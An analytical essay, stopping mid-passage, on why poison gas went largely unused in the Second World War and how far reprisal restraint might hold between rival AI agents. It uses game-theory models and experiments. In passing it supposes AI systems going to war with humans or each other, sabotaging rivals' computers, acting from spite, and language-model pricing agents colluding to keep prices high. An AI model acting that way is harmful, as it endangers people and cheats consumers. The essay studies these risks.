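# Where the Second World War restraint on poison gas fails as a precedent for rival AI systems

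## Why did both sides hold back poison gas in the Second World War?

Poison gas was an ordinary weapon by the end of the First World War. German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, and both sides soon used worse agents. By the armistice, the main belligerents had suffered nearly 1.3 million military gas casualties, according to *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1988). Many people expected the next war to bring more gas, this time dropped on cities from the air. Between 1939 and 1945 the belligerents prepared over half a million tons of chemical weapons. They also burned each other's cities, and Germany murdered civilians in gas chambers. Yet the main powers hardly ever used gas in battle against an enemy that could retaliate with gas.

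The best-known explanation is that each side feared the other would retaliate. People now ask whether the same fear would restrain rival AI systems. Here, that term means advanced AI agents that have partly opposed goals and can each harm what the other values. They may act for different states, for different firms or for themselves.

Here, "first use" means using a withheld weapon before the rival does, and "retaliation in kind" means answering an attack with the same sort of weapon. "Reprisal restraint" means holding back because the other side would retaliate in kind.

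The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its manufacture or storage, and it set no penalties. About thirty states ratified it while reserving the right to retaliate if attacked, so Weekly calls it at best a "no first use" agreement. Britain, France and Germany had ratified it, and at the start of the war they assured each other that they would keep to it. Japan and the United States had not ratified it.

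### Where armies did use gas

There were large exceptions to this restraint. Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft over Ethiopian soldiers, villagers, cattle and rivers after invading in 1935. Japan used gas in China from 1937 onward, and by 1939 the Chinese claimed 886 instances. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened Japan with retaliation "in full measure" if it continued. Japan did continue, and the United States did not retaliate, even after two American officers examined Chinese gas casualties near Hengyang in June 1944.

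Some troops also used gas on a small scale against enemies who could retaliate in kind, but this did not lead to a gas war. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo in 1939, and Japanese commanders in desperate positions ordered their men to throw hydrogen cyanide grenades at Americans on Guadalcanal in January 1943.

So armies used gas on any significant scale only against people who could not retaliate with it, as we would expect if fear of reprisal explained the restraint. But the victims' lack of protection could also explain the pattern. Ethiopian and Chinese troops had little protection, and gas works far better against men without masks. After the China campaign, senior Japanese officers thought gas might be of some use against a badly protected enemy but not much use against a modern army. An army that reasoned this way would not have used gas on the Americans, whether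 or not it feared retaliation.

### Fear of retaliation

Separating the two readings requires looking at moments when gas would have been militarily useful even against a well-equipped enemy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) did this country by country in its 1971 history of chemical and biological warfare.

The Normandy landings of June 1944 are the best example of gas going unused when it might have helped. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground troops there, wrote afterwards that his men would have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach if the Germans had used even a light sprinkling of persistent gas. The chief of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service thought heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. Hermann Ochsner, the general who commanded Germany's chemical troops, also believed that using gas would have favoured Germany, and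 he expected no technical difficulties.

Germany still held back, which SIPRI attributes to Allied deterrence. The Allies controlled the air over Germany, where civilians were badly short of gas masks. If Germany had used gas on the beaches, the Allies planned to mount two operations against German cities within forty-eight hours, with formations of 400 bombers carrying only gas. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that sensible army people thought gas warfare "utterly insane" given Allied air superiority.

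The Allies had made the threat publicly. Churchill declared in May 1942 that Britain would treat gas used against the Soviet Union as gas used against itself, and would use gas across Germany in return. Roosevelt promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" in June 1943. Bad intelligence strengthened the threats by leading each side to overestimate the other's stocks. Only Germany had nerve agents, tabun and sarin, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies held, but its experts could not believe that the Allies lacked them. According to one much-repeated story, they noticed that American publications had stopped mentioning insecticide research and concluded that the Americans had found nerve gas, when the Americans were actually keeping DDT secret.

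Allied leaders also feared gas attacks. For most of the war they could not rule out severe attacks on British cities, and that worry held the Americans back even in the Pacific. A captured Soviet chemical officer later gave several reasons why the retreating Red Army did not use gas in 1941, including lost stores and poor discipline, but "above all" he cited the greater disorder that German retaliation would have caused.

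Much of this testimony comes from men with a personal stake in it. Speer was on trial for his life and had reason to present himself as a restraining influence. SIPRI itself warns that Ochsner's account is one man's view. But the military facts behind their statements are less doubtful, and for Germany in 1944 they are enough to make fear of reprisal a convincing explanation.

Fear of retaliation explains other periods less well. Until about mid-1943 Germany had the advantage in any exchange of gas attacks on cities, but it did not exploit it. By the summer of 1945 Japan had almost no means of hurting the United States with gas, yet the United States did not use it either. In the last months of Nazi Germany, the threat to destroy German cities had lost much of its force. The senior Nazis Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann were pressing for the use of nerve gas in the autumn of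 1944. Speer recalled Hitler musing at a conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance, but nobody there took up the idea and Hitler dropped it. SIPRI mentions considerable but inconclusive evidence that Hitler did authorise gas near the end. If he did, something other than his own fear of retaliation kept it from being used.

### Armies that did not want it

Frederic Brown, a US Army officer, argued in his 1968 book *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* that armed forces held back because they had never adopted gas as a normal weapon, with the necessary training, doctrine and supplies. He considered this failure, called non-assimilation, a stronger restraint than fear of retaliation.

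Soldiers had practical reasons to dislike gas. A modest change in the weather could multiply the weight of munitions needed for a given effect by ten or twenty. Gas drifted onto friendly troops and lingered on ground they wanted to cross. Using it meant bringing up masks, protective clothing, decontaminants and extra medical services, without reducing the army's other burdens. *Why Not Poison?* (Meselson, 1969), a review of Brown's book, quotes Brown's line that "Gas substituted for nothing."

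Gas was poorly suited to fast offensives, which explains German restraint in the early campaigns better than fear does. The attacks on Poland, France and the Soviet Union depended on speed, and gas would have clogged the supply lines and contaminated the roads ahead. It also needed close coordination between neighbouring units, but German doctrine left local commanders free to decide how to carry out their orders. Ochsner wrote that chemical agents could only have slowed such operations. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that many of the newest agents could not yet be delivered, and that quick victories and a growing shortage of raw materials led Germany to neglect gas, independently of any fear of the Allies.

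Accounts differ on how prepared the belligerents were. SIPRI judges that until 1941 or 1942 nobody had enough gas to start a chemical war except as a last resort. Weekly, however, credits Britain with enough by December 1941 to retaliate effectively on the ground and from the air, and the historian Ulf Schmidt argued in 2017 against the claim that the Allies were unprepared. Distinguishing first use from retaliation resolves some of the disagreement. American planners put the stocks needed for first use at four times those needed for retaliation, so a country could be ready to retaliate while still far short of what it needed to attack first.

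Brown's best evidence is that the United States never reached a decision on using gas against Japan in 1945. Germany had surrendered, so it could no longer retaliate against London. Roosevelt, who detested gas, was dead. Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels had inflicted terrible losses on American forces on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, and the Chemical Warfare Service was recommending gas against such defences. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the possibility of using it. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered more chemical munitions but gave them no priority in shipping. They had not seriously debated first use by the time President Truman left for the Potsdam conference in July, and the first atomic bomb test on 16 July then displaced the question. Brown's central explanation is "the general military disinterest in gas", which had left the forces too unprepared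 for the question to come up in time.

Even here, some fear of retaliation remained. American intelligence still overestimated Japan's chemical forces and believed they could do great harm to the landing troops and to civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, opposed using gas on moral grounds. The case is good evidence that reluctance mattered, but it does not separate the effect of reluctance from that of the other restraints.

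A deeper problem with ranking disinterest above fear is that the disinterest may have come partly from fear. Brown thought gas plainly effective for an army that could use it alone, but no army could: "Once the enemy retaliated, the game did not appear worth the candle." On that account, generals had little interest in gas partly because they expected retaliation. Meselson calls it almost axiomatic that a weapon needs military acceptance and preparation before anyone can use it. He is right, but this doesn't explain why acceptance never came. Fear of reprisal probably caused some of the neglect during the 1920s and 1930s. The neglect then continued after the fear had weakened, and kept the question from reaching political leaders.

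### Law and disgust

Others credit a norm, a shared sense that gas was not a permissible weapon. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), argue that deterrence, understood as a plain calculation of gains and losses, cannot by itself explain why states did not use chemical or nuclear weapons. In their view, the taboo helped make gas a deterrent in the first place. Governments singled out gas as something to threaten and renounce, but exchanged no such promises about artillery shells, and it is hard to see why without the stigma. Some Americans thought it illegitimate to gas Japanese soldiers in caves even though American troops burned them there with flamethrowers, and any difference in cruelty is too small to explain that view.

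Personal revulsion mattered where one person had the final say. Roosevelt's planners assumed for years that he would refuse to start a gas war. British mustard gas had injured Hitler in October 1918, and he also seems to have disliked the weapon. German officers assumed he would not order its use. But his dislike is weak evidence for the force of a moral norm, since he was responsible for the death camps.

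SIPRI regards the law as having had almost no direct effect on wartime decisions, and as having mattered mainly earlier, when it slowed armies' acceptance of gas. On this view, the norm contributed to the armies' failure to assimilate gas, much as fear did by Brown's own account.

The norm against gas could also fail. In September 1944, 23 per cent of Americans polled favoured using gas on Japanese cities. In June 1945, 40 per cent favoured using it if it would reduce American casualties. The questions were different, but the second result suggests that many Americans did not find gas unthinkable. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, treats Marshall's 1945 proposal as a conflict between two norms, and argues that such a conflict can make people willing to break a weapons taboo they otherwise respect.

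A 2019 statistical analysis of twentieth-century wars found that the norm against using chemical weapons was the most convincing explanation for the decline of chemical warfare. In *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, Allison and Herzog (2019) replied that the analysis presented some of its data inaccurately and that other explanations could undermine its result. They concluded that the question remains open, which seems fair.

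### The same enemies and two other forbidden weapons

Between the wars, governments had condemned three ways of fighting: poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, and the bombing of civilians. In 1939 Britain and Germany wanted limits on all three, and each had reason to fear the other's retaliation. Only the limit on gas lasted. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) tried to explain why by examining what each side did after an accident or an apparent breach.

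At sea the limit failed almost at once. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people. Hitler had given strict orders to spare such ships, and the submarine's captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. Britain called the attack deliberate and took defensive measures, which German submariners cited when they asked for the restrictions to be lifted. By October they could attack British shipping largely without restriction. In December, by contrast, a British submarine that met the German liner *Bremen* surfaced and ordered it to stop for a search, as the rules required. The submarine lost its target when a German aircraft appeared.

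The roles were reversed in the air war. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly by mistake, and Germany did not respond in kind. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city instead, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day and sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin, although he had good reason to suspect an accident.

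Gas produced incidents at least as alarming, and both sides tried to explain them away. After the attack at the Jaslo bridge, the German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish leadership had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using it as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas burns, but headquarters judged the evidence insufficient. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. According to Weekly, the gas killed 83 people and injured 617. The Allies censored the news, and when they could no longer keep it secret, they prepared a statement that their policy had not changed. At Anzio a German shell set off an Allied gas dump, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was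 an accident, and the German commander believed him.

Legro uses military culture, the beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight, to explain why restraint held for gas but not for submarine attacks or bombing. The German submarine arm had trained to attack trade, while the Royal Navy focused on battleships and considered such attacks a weaker power's method. The Royal Air Force had advocated bombing to break enemy morale since the First World War, while the German air force mainly prepared to support the army. In each case the side that believed in a weapon treated an accident as a reason to use it more freely. Nobody with influence in either army believed in gas. British officers remembered it as a nuisance that had brought civilian chemists into their affairs, and in 1944 the air staff did not want to give up high explosive and incendiaries to make room for it.

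The comparison with submarine warfare and bombing weakens any account that relies on fear alone, but it does not rule fear out, because the three threats of reprisal were not equally strong. Britain depended on seaborne trade, and its navy swept much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas at the beginning of the war, so a British threat to answer submarine attacks in kind could not have carried much weight. The threat to answer bombing was weak for a different reason. A crew aiming at a factory in the dark might hit houses, and neither government could be certain whether such hits were accidental or deliberate. Gas was easier to distinguish from other weapons.

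Legro answers the suggestion that culture merely followed strategy with a British example. In 1942 Britain chose to overlook Japanese gas attacks in China for a strategic reason, its fear for India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of such attacks. Two countries and a handful of incidents are too little evidence to show how much of the restraint came from culture and how much from fear. But fear of reprisal was present in all three cases and failed to produce restraint in two, so something else must have contributed to the restraint on gas.

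### Eight conditions

The rival accounts suggest eight things that helped keep gas out of the war, though not all of them applied everywhere or for the whole six years.

1. Both sides are vulnerable. Japan experimented freely with gas while its own cities were out of reach. Once American bombers had bases within range in 1944, it all but shut down chemical weapons production.

2. Each side has a survivable reply, a means of retaliation that a first strike cannot destroy. Gas on a beach would have left the enemy's bombers intact, and the enemy could then have waited for a better moment or hit an ally instead.

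3. Breaches are visible and attributable. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. When Churchill extended his pledge to the Soviet Union, many in the British military were alarmed, because they had no way to check a Soviet report that Germany had used gas.

4. There is time to check an alarm. A false alarm is a belief that the rival has broken the restraint when it has not. After a British raid on Kassel in 1943, German preparations for a gas reply were already under way when doctors examined the bodies and found no gas.

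5. Few people decide, and they control the weapons. From December 1942 only the American president could order even a retaliatory gas attack. Germany kept its chemical stocks inside its own borders so that no desperate field commander could start a gas war, although this would have slowed its reply.

6. First use promises little. British and American planners concluded in 1943 that gas would add nothing decisive to the bombing of Germany. Normandy was the awkward exception, since there Germany stood to gain a great deal and the threat of reprisal had to carry most of the load.

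7. A clear line separates use from non-use. In France neither side used even irritant gases in battle, though both had plenty. Soviet chemical units reportedly went without smoke screens in 1941 in case Germany called the smoke gas.

8. The forces that would have to use the weapon are unready and reluctant. This is non-assimilation again, and in the American case it was still at work in July 1945, when Japan could no longer threaten much of a reply.

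## What must be true for fear of reprisal to restrain two rivals?

Some of the eight wartime conditions made first use less attractive, while others made a reply more likely or more painful. A small model shows how far one can make up for a shortage of another. Take two rivals, each able to start using a means of harm that both have withheld. Five quantities matter to the side that is thinking of starting:

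- g is what it gains per unit of time from first use, until the rival replies.
- L is what it loses per unit of time after the reply. For simplicity, the rival loses the same amount.
- q is the probability that the rival detects the breach, traces it and answers it. If the rival fails to do so, the gain continues.
- T is the time between first use and the reply.
- r is the rate at which the side discounts the future. A gain at time t counts today for e^(−rt) of its face value, and a steady gain of 1 forever is worth 1/r.

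Let continued restraint be worth zero. If nobody ever answered, first use would be worth g/r. A reply at time T turns a gain of g into a loss of L, so the attacker is worse off by g + L in every later unit of time. Seen from today, that whole drop is worth e^(−rT) × (g + L)/r, and it happens with probability q. So:

value of first use = g/r − q × e^(−rT) × (g + L)/r

Restraint pays when this value is zero or less. Multiplying by r and rearranging gives:

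q × e^(−rT) ≥ g/(g + L)

The left side is the chance of a reprisal, discounted for delay, and the right side is the threshold it must reach.

Suppose g = 1 and L = 4, so that the loss from a reply is four times the gain from first use. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.2. If L is only 0.25, the threshold rises to 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the chance of a reply, q, is 0.9 and the discount rate is 5 per cent a month, restraint is still the better choice when L = 4 as long as the reply comes within 30 months, but when L = 0.25 the reply must come within about ten weeks. If q drops to 0.75, even an immediate reply cannot sustain restraint when L = 0.25.

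It is easy to overestimate q, because the victim must notice the breach, trace it and decide to answer. If each step is 80 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, q is only about 0.51.

The model simplifies one that the political scientist James Fearon built for agreements between states in general. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) assumed that a state always notices a violation after a "detection lag", and that both sides then stop cooperating for good. Setting q to 1 and the value of cooperation to zero turns his condition into the one above. He chose permanent punishment for convenience and says that no substantive result depends critically on it. Temporary punishment would hurt less, which amounts to a smaller L.

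Fearon also found that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by breaking them. Similarly, restraint through fear of reprisal lasts only if it deters the more tempted rival, because the inequality has to hold for each rival's own g and L.

### Where the wartime conditions fit

| Wartime condition | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides are vulnerable | L | Makes the reply painful for either side |
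| Each side has a survivable reply | q, L | Stops a first strike from preventing or weakening the answer |
| Breaches are visible and attributable | q, T | Makes an answer likelier and quicker |
| There is time to check an alarm | T | Avoids mistaken replies, but lengthens T |
| Few people decide | g, r | Leaves fewer people whose temptation matters |
| First use promises little | g | Lowers the threshold |
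| A clear line separates use from non-use | None directly | The model assumes that both sides agree on what a breach is |
| Forces are unready and reluctant | g, in part | Preparation eats into the gain |

The inequality does not account well for the time needed to check whether an alarm is real. It favours a short T, because a quick reply cuts the attacker's gain, but it does not include false alarms. A rival that replies to breaches that never happened punishes restraint as well as attack, which gives the other side less reason to hold back.

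The number of people who decide matters because the inequality has to hold for everyone able to start. A field commander about to lose his position has a high g, and he may care little about what happens to distant cities next month. A government close to collapse has a high r for a similar reason. This is one possible reason the threat to German cities lost its force in the last months of the war.

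The model largely leaves out the clear line, the taboo and military culture. One could count shame as part of L, but that would not explain why gas in particular was shameful, or why submariners and soldiers reacted so differently to accidents.

The American case in 1945 shows why the omission matters. Japan was hardly able to reply in kind, so the actual L for the United States was close to zero and the threshold close to 1, and first use should have been worthwhile if it offered any net gain. Overestimates of Japan's stocks explain part of the restraint, since a government acts on its own estimate of L. The net gain was also smaller than it looked, because, as *Why Not Poison?* notes, wartime shipping could not carry enough even of the conventional weapons. But leaders never seriously debated whether to use gas, and a model of people weighing gains against losses cannot capture that.

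### Conflicts that both sides would rather avoid

Even when the inequality holds for both rivals, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. A side that expects the other to strike gains nothing by waiting, so the two may end up exchanging strikes that neither wanted.

Fearon (1995) offered two main explanations of why rational states might fight a war that leaves both worse off. The states may have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to credibly commit to a bargain that both prefer. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies these explanations to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. It also adds miscoordination, which Fearon had set aside by assuming that states reach a mutually good outcome whenever a stable one exists.

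The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the standard bargaining model to show how private information can prevent a settlement. Suppose two rivals dispute something worth 1, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. But if each privately puts its own chance at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56, and no split can satisfy both. A strong side may not be able to solve this by announcing its strength, because a weaker side would make the same announcement.

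With gas, however, Germany's ignorance strengthened the restraint. Germany mistakenly believed that the Allies had nerve agents, which raised the L it feared, and proof that they had none would have weakened the restraint. Clifton is right that openness can make peaceful bargains possible, but that does not mean openness strengthens every threat of reprisal.

**Inability to commit.** A rival that is growing stronger cannot easily convince its opponent that it won't use its strength later. If one side will be able to destroy the other's means of reply in a year, the other has little reason to trust its promise of restraint and a reason to act before then. Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between humans and AI systems, because AI abilities may jump suddenly and AI systems may help to improve themselves. He cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents can often bargain their way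 through gradual shifts in power, and he considers sudden shifts among the most dangerous. Goldstein writes about war between AI and humanity, but his reasoning applies equally to two AI systems that improve at different speeds.

**Miscoordination.** Goldstein illustrates miscoordination with a choice between limited and total war. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. The lack of a clear line matters here because an obvious limit gives each side reason to expect the other to stop at it.

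Goldstein, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, adds that such limits often need some symmetry so that each side can answer a breach in kind. He doubts that humans and AI systems have enough in common for this. Two AI systems might have more in common, unless one served a country that could lose cities in a reprisal and the other served a firm, which has no cities.

Greater intelligence would help with some of this. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them, or could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But he gives several reasons why such solutions might come late or never. An agent in a close race might not have time to design a more transparent successor. Early systems might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect one another. And rivals might need resource-intensive simulations of a very complex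 agent's behavior to establish how willing it is to fight.

Two agents could fail to coordinate even if both were perfectly honest and always kept their promises, because one may have to commit itself before it knows what the other has committed to. Intelligence cannot reveal a commitment that the other agent has not yet made.

A capable agent might also mind conflict less than the model assumes. Clifton points out that training an AI to beat others, rather than to do well in absolute terms, could favour spite. Suppose an agent counts half of its rival's loss as a gain. An L of 4 then counts as 2, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to a third, even without including any satisfaction the agent gets from the first attack.

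### The atomic bomb and the gas precedent

Because the belligerents had not used gas, some observers hoped after the war that governments could outlaw the atomic bomb too. Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, thought the comparison unsound. In his chapter *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), he conceded that the treaty against gas had been important, but wrote that one war proved little about the next, even for gas.

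His main objection was that gas and the bomb represented "two wholly different orders of magnitude in military utility". Gas competed for space in aircraft with high explosive and jellied petrol, which planners thought at least as effective. Masks and decontamination units could reduce its effects, but there was no comparable defence against the atomic bomb. Neither side had wanted to be blamed for breaking the treaty when it stood to gain so little from gas, whereas an atomic attack was almost certain to have fundamental or decisive effects.

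In the model's terms, Brodie's objection is that g was small for gas and would be enormous for the bomb. But L would be enormous too. If both grow a hundredfold, the threshold does not change, so a more destructive weapon is not automatically harder to restrain. Restraint then depends heavily on whether the side attacked first can still retaliate.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker need not fear retaliation. A good chance of retaliation, or the belief in a good chance, would be enough to restrain an attacker. He thought that destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing one's own might be worth little. He therefore wanted the retaliatory force kept apart from the cities, widely dispersed, and underground as far as possible.

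He worried that once a war was under way, each side might fear that it would soon lose the ability to use its bombs, or that the enemy was about to use them first. The side with the weaker industry might even welcome an exchange that reduced both to the same level.

Frederick Dunn saw a further problem with a treaty against possessing the bomb. In his introduction to the draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, he observed that the more states kept such a treaty, the more a secret violator stood to gain. If all the others complied, g would rise for the violator and no state could retaliate. The Geneva Protocol avoided this problem because it let states keep their gas. Brodie likewise thought a war was more likely to be fought without atomic bombs if both sides had plenty from the start than if neither had any.

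Nobody has used an atomic weapon in war since 1945, which is the outcome the optimists hoped for. But states also built large, protected retaliatory forces of the kind Brodie had recommended, and nuclear powers have not fought each other in a war on the scale he had in mind. The record therefore supports the idea that fear of reprisal can restrain states from using a very useful weapon, but gives little support to the idea that the bomb would go unused for the same reasons as gas.

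### What other weapons add

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, looked at a much longer run of cases, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the treaties on landmines. They argue that restraint succeeds only if states want it, which depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. It must also be feasible, which means that the limits are clear, states can comply and check on each other, and few enough states have to agree. Earlier bans on similar weapons help. A treaty's legal status makes almost no difference, and in wartime fear of reprisal restrains armies more than the world's disapproval does.

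They compare the two world wars. Treaties banned gas before both, but in 1915 nobody yet knew how little it would achieve. Germany was desperate to break the stalemate and afraid that France would use gas first. Mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have fed that fear. By 1939 everyone had seen gas fail to decide a war. In the model's terms, generals in 1915 had to guess g, and they overestimated it. Rivals with a new AI capability would be closer to the situation of 1915 than to that of 1939, since they could not know what first use would bring without trying it.

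Restraint also requires that each side be able to comply. Limits on submarines and bombers broke down partly because crews could not obey them and still fight effectively. A principal that could not fully control its AI agent might be unable to keep a promise of restraint, even if it sincerely wanted to.

Historical cases probably make restraint look easier than it is. Fearon pointed out in 1998 that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. Recorded agreements therefore come disproportionately from areas where states could hope to detect cheating.

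AI may not be such an area. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is impractical, partly because "no AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas", though they see room for limits on specific uses. Those limits would be hard to verify, since a smart missile can look the same from the outside as a dumb one. Inspectors could examine the software, but after they left, a state could update it much faster than it could build more missiles.

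## Do faster decisions make restraint stronger or weaker?

The restraint inequality is easier to satisfy when retaliation is quick, and AI agents could retaliate in seconds where wartime governments needed days. That speed might help them deter each other more effectively than Britain and Germany did, but it also leaves less time to find out whether the rival did anything.

Faster reprisals often strengthen deterrence less than one might expect. In the earlier example, the attacker discounted the future by 5 per cent a month. At that rate, a day's delay reduces the weight of the threat in the attacker's calculation by only about 0.2 per cent, so cutting the delay from a day to a thousandth of a second adds almost nothing to deterrence.

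Speed matters much more when the contest is fast. If two AI systems expect to settle their struggle within days, and each therefore discounts the future by 5 per cent an hour, the thirty months the victim had for its reply shrink to thirty hours. Speed also matters if an attacker could take most of what it wants at once, or could destroy the victim's means of reply before the victim acts. The inequality assumes the attacker gains evenly over time, so it understates the value of a quick reply in these cases.

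### Quick replies in the laboratory

The best evidence that quick replies support cooperation comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play it for sixty seconds at a time. In some sessions, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's choices immediately. In others, they chose only once, or could change their choice only at eight fixed intervals.

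| How often players could act | Median share of time in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Once | 0% |
| Eight times a minute | 25% |
| At any moment | 89% |

With the payoffs that made cooperation hardest, median cooperation was zero when the minute was divided into eight intervals and 81 per cent in continuous play. In further sessions with between two and sixty intervals, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the intervals became shorter.

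Fast responses limit how much a player can lose by waiting for the other to defect first. In one version of the game, two cooperators earned 10 points each over a full minute and two defectors earned 4 each, while a lone defector earned 18 and its partner nothing. A player who cooperates until the other defects, and then defects after a delay of T minutes, can lose at most 12 × T points compared with the best possible plan. This is the 8 extra points a minute it misses by not defecting first, plus the 4 points a minute it loses by cooperating alone, over the length of the delay. The students typically answered a defection in about 0.6 seconds, or a hundredth of a minute, so they could lose at most 0.12 points. When the minute was divided into eight intervals, the delay was an eighth of a minute and they could lose up to 1.5 points, which made defecting first much more tempting.

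Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, ran a similar game with 192 students in Bologna, who could switch about six times a second. They varied the game's length and whether the players knew when it would end. In games of sixty seconds, median cooperation was 84 per cent with a known end and 85 per cent with a random one. In games of about twenty seconds, it was 79 per cent with a known end but only 47 per cent with a random one. Quick replies therefore do not guarantee cooperation when the relationship may be very short.

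Both experiments made restraint easier than it would be between armed rivals. The screen showed every defection correctly and at once, so the chance of detection was close to 1. Neither player could disable the other. Mistakes also did little damage, and players who defected before the last ten seconds in Friedman and Oprea's experiment went back to cooperating of their own accord 82 per cent of the time. A rival that has lost a city or a power grid has less reason to accept an offer to resume cooperation.

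Fast reactions can also help companies avoid undercutting each other. Friedman and Oprea cite a computerised system from the early 1990s that let US airlines change their fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped the airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to two billion dollars.

Pricing software can learn such behaviour without instructions to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one to undercut, the other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer,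 2024) found that agents built on language models also reached high prices, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went. These studies show that artificial agents can arrive at something like reprisal restraint by themselves, but here too the agents could see each other's past prices exactly.

### Acting often on noisy evidence

Speed can weaken restraint when each side sees only an unreliable sign of what the other is doing. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes a lower interest rate, shorter periods between actions and quicker reports, all of which could make a relationship seem faster. These changes are equivalent only when information is perfect. When it is imperfect, more frequent action can make cooperation harder.

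Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved a stronger result about two firms that agree to limit their output. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which depends on their total output and on chance. If the price falls too far, they suspect cheating and start a price war. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that when price information is continuous but noisy and the firms can react quickly enough, no such agreement earns them more than competing would.

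Suppose two AI systems have agreed not to interfere with each other's computers, and each tracks a daily score of faults in its own machines. A full day of interference raises the score by 2. Chance alone varies it with a standard deviation of 1.

If the victim decides once a day and retaliates whenever the score is at least 2 above normal, a full day of interference leads to retaliation half the time. Chance alone leads to retaliation on about 2.3 per cent of days, so interference raises the risk by about 48 percentage points.

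Now suppose both sides act a hundred times a day. Interference during one interval raises that interval's score by only 0.02. The score's standard deviation falls less sharply, to 0.1, because random variation across the hundred intervals partly cancels over the day. Interference used to raise the score by two standard deviations, and now raises it by a fifth of one.

A cheat also gains only a hundredth as much from one interval, so a hundredth of the extra risk, about 0.48 percentage points, is enough to deter it. But to create that much extra risk, the victim must set its alarm so that chance alone triggers it in about one interval in 150. With a hundred intervals a day, the victim will retaliate by mistake at least once on nearly half of all days.

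Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why continuing to judge a whole day's evidence together is not a remedy if the players can change their behaviour during the day. After a morning of good scores, a player knows that retaliation is unlikely and can cheat in the afternoon. After a bad morning, it can behave better to avoid retaliation, and with the two firms, it can expect the other to bear part of the cost. This makes cheating in the morning more tempting too.

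The result holds only when news arrives without sudden events and the signal does not reveal which player cheated. A gas attack was a sudden event. Pearce and colleagues studied signals that arrive as separate events, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz report that some cooperation can survive frequent action in that setting if the events are signs of cheating. If they are signs of good behaviour, cooperation cannot survive in the cases Pearce and colleagues examined. Speed therefore most threatens restraint on harms that resemble bad luck, such as small corruptions of data or a slow drain on computing power. Restraint on an attack that blacks out a city would be easier to keep at high speed, because the victim would not need to infer the attack from a gradual change in an average.

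A real cartel dealt with the problem by slowing down. Producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to police their agreement by watching the market price. The American company ADM was overproducing, but the other producers could not tell from the price who was responsible. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and agreed that any company that sold more than its share would have to buy from those that had sold less. The monthly totals contained less noise, and the producers could see from the individual figures which company was cheating.

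Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested the theory on students at Tilburg. Two players each chose a high or low output and saw only a price that included a random shock. They could change their output every round, every second round or every third. In theory, the payoffs allowed lasting cooperation only when players could change output every second round.

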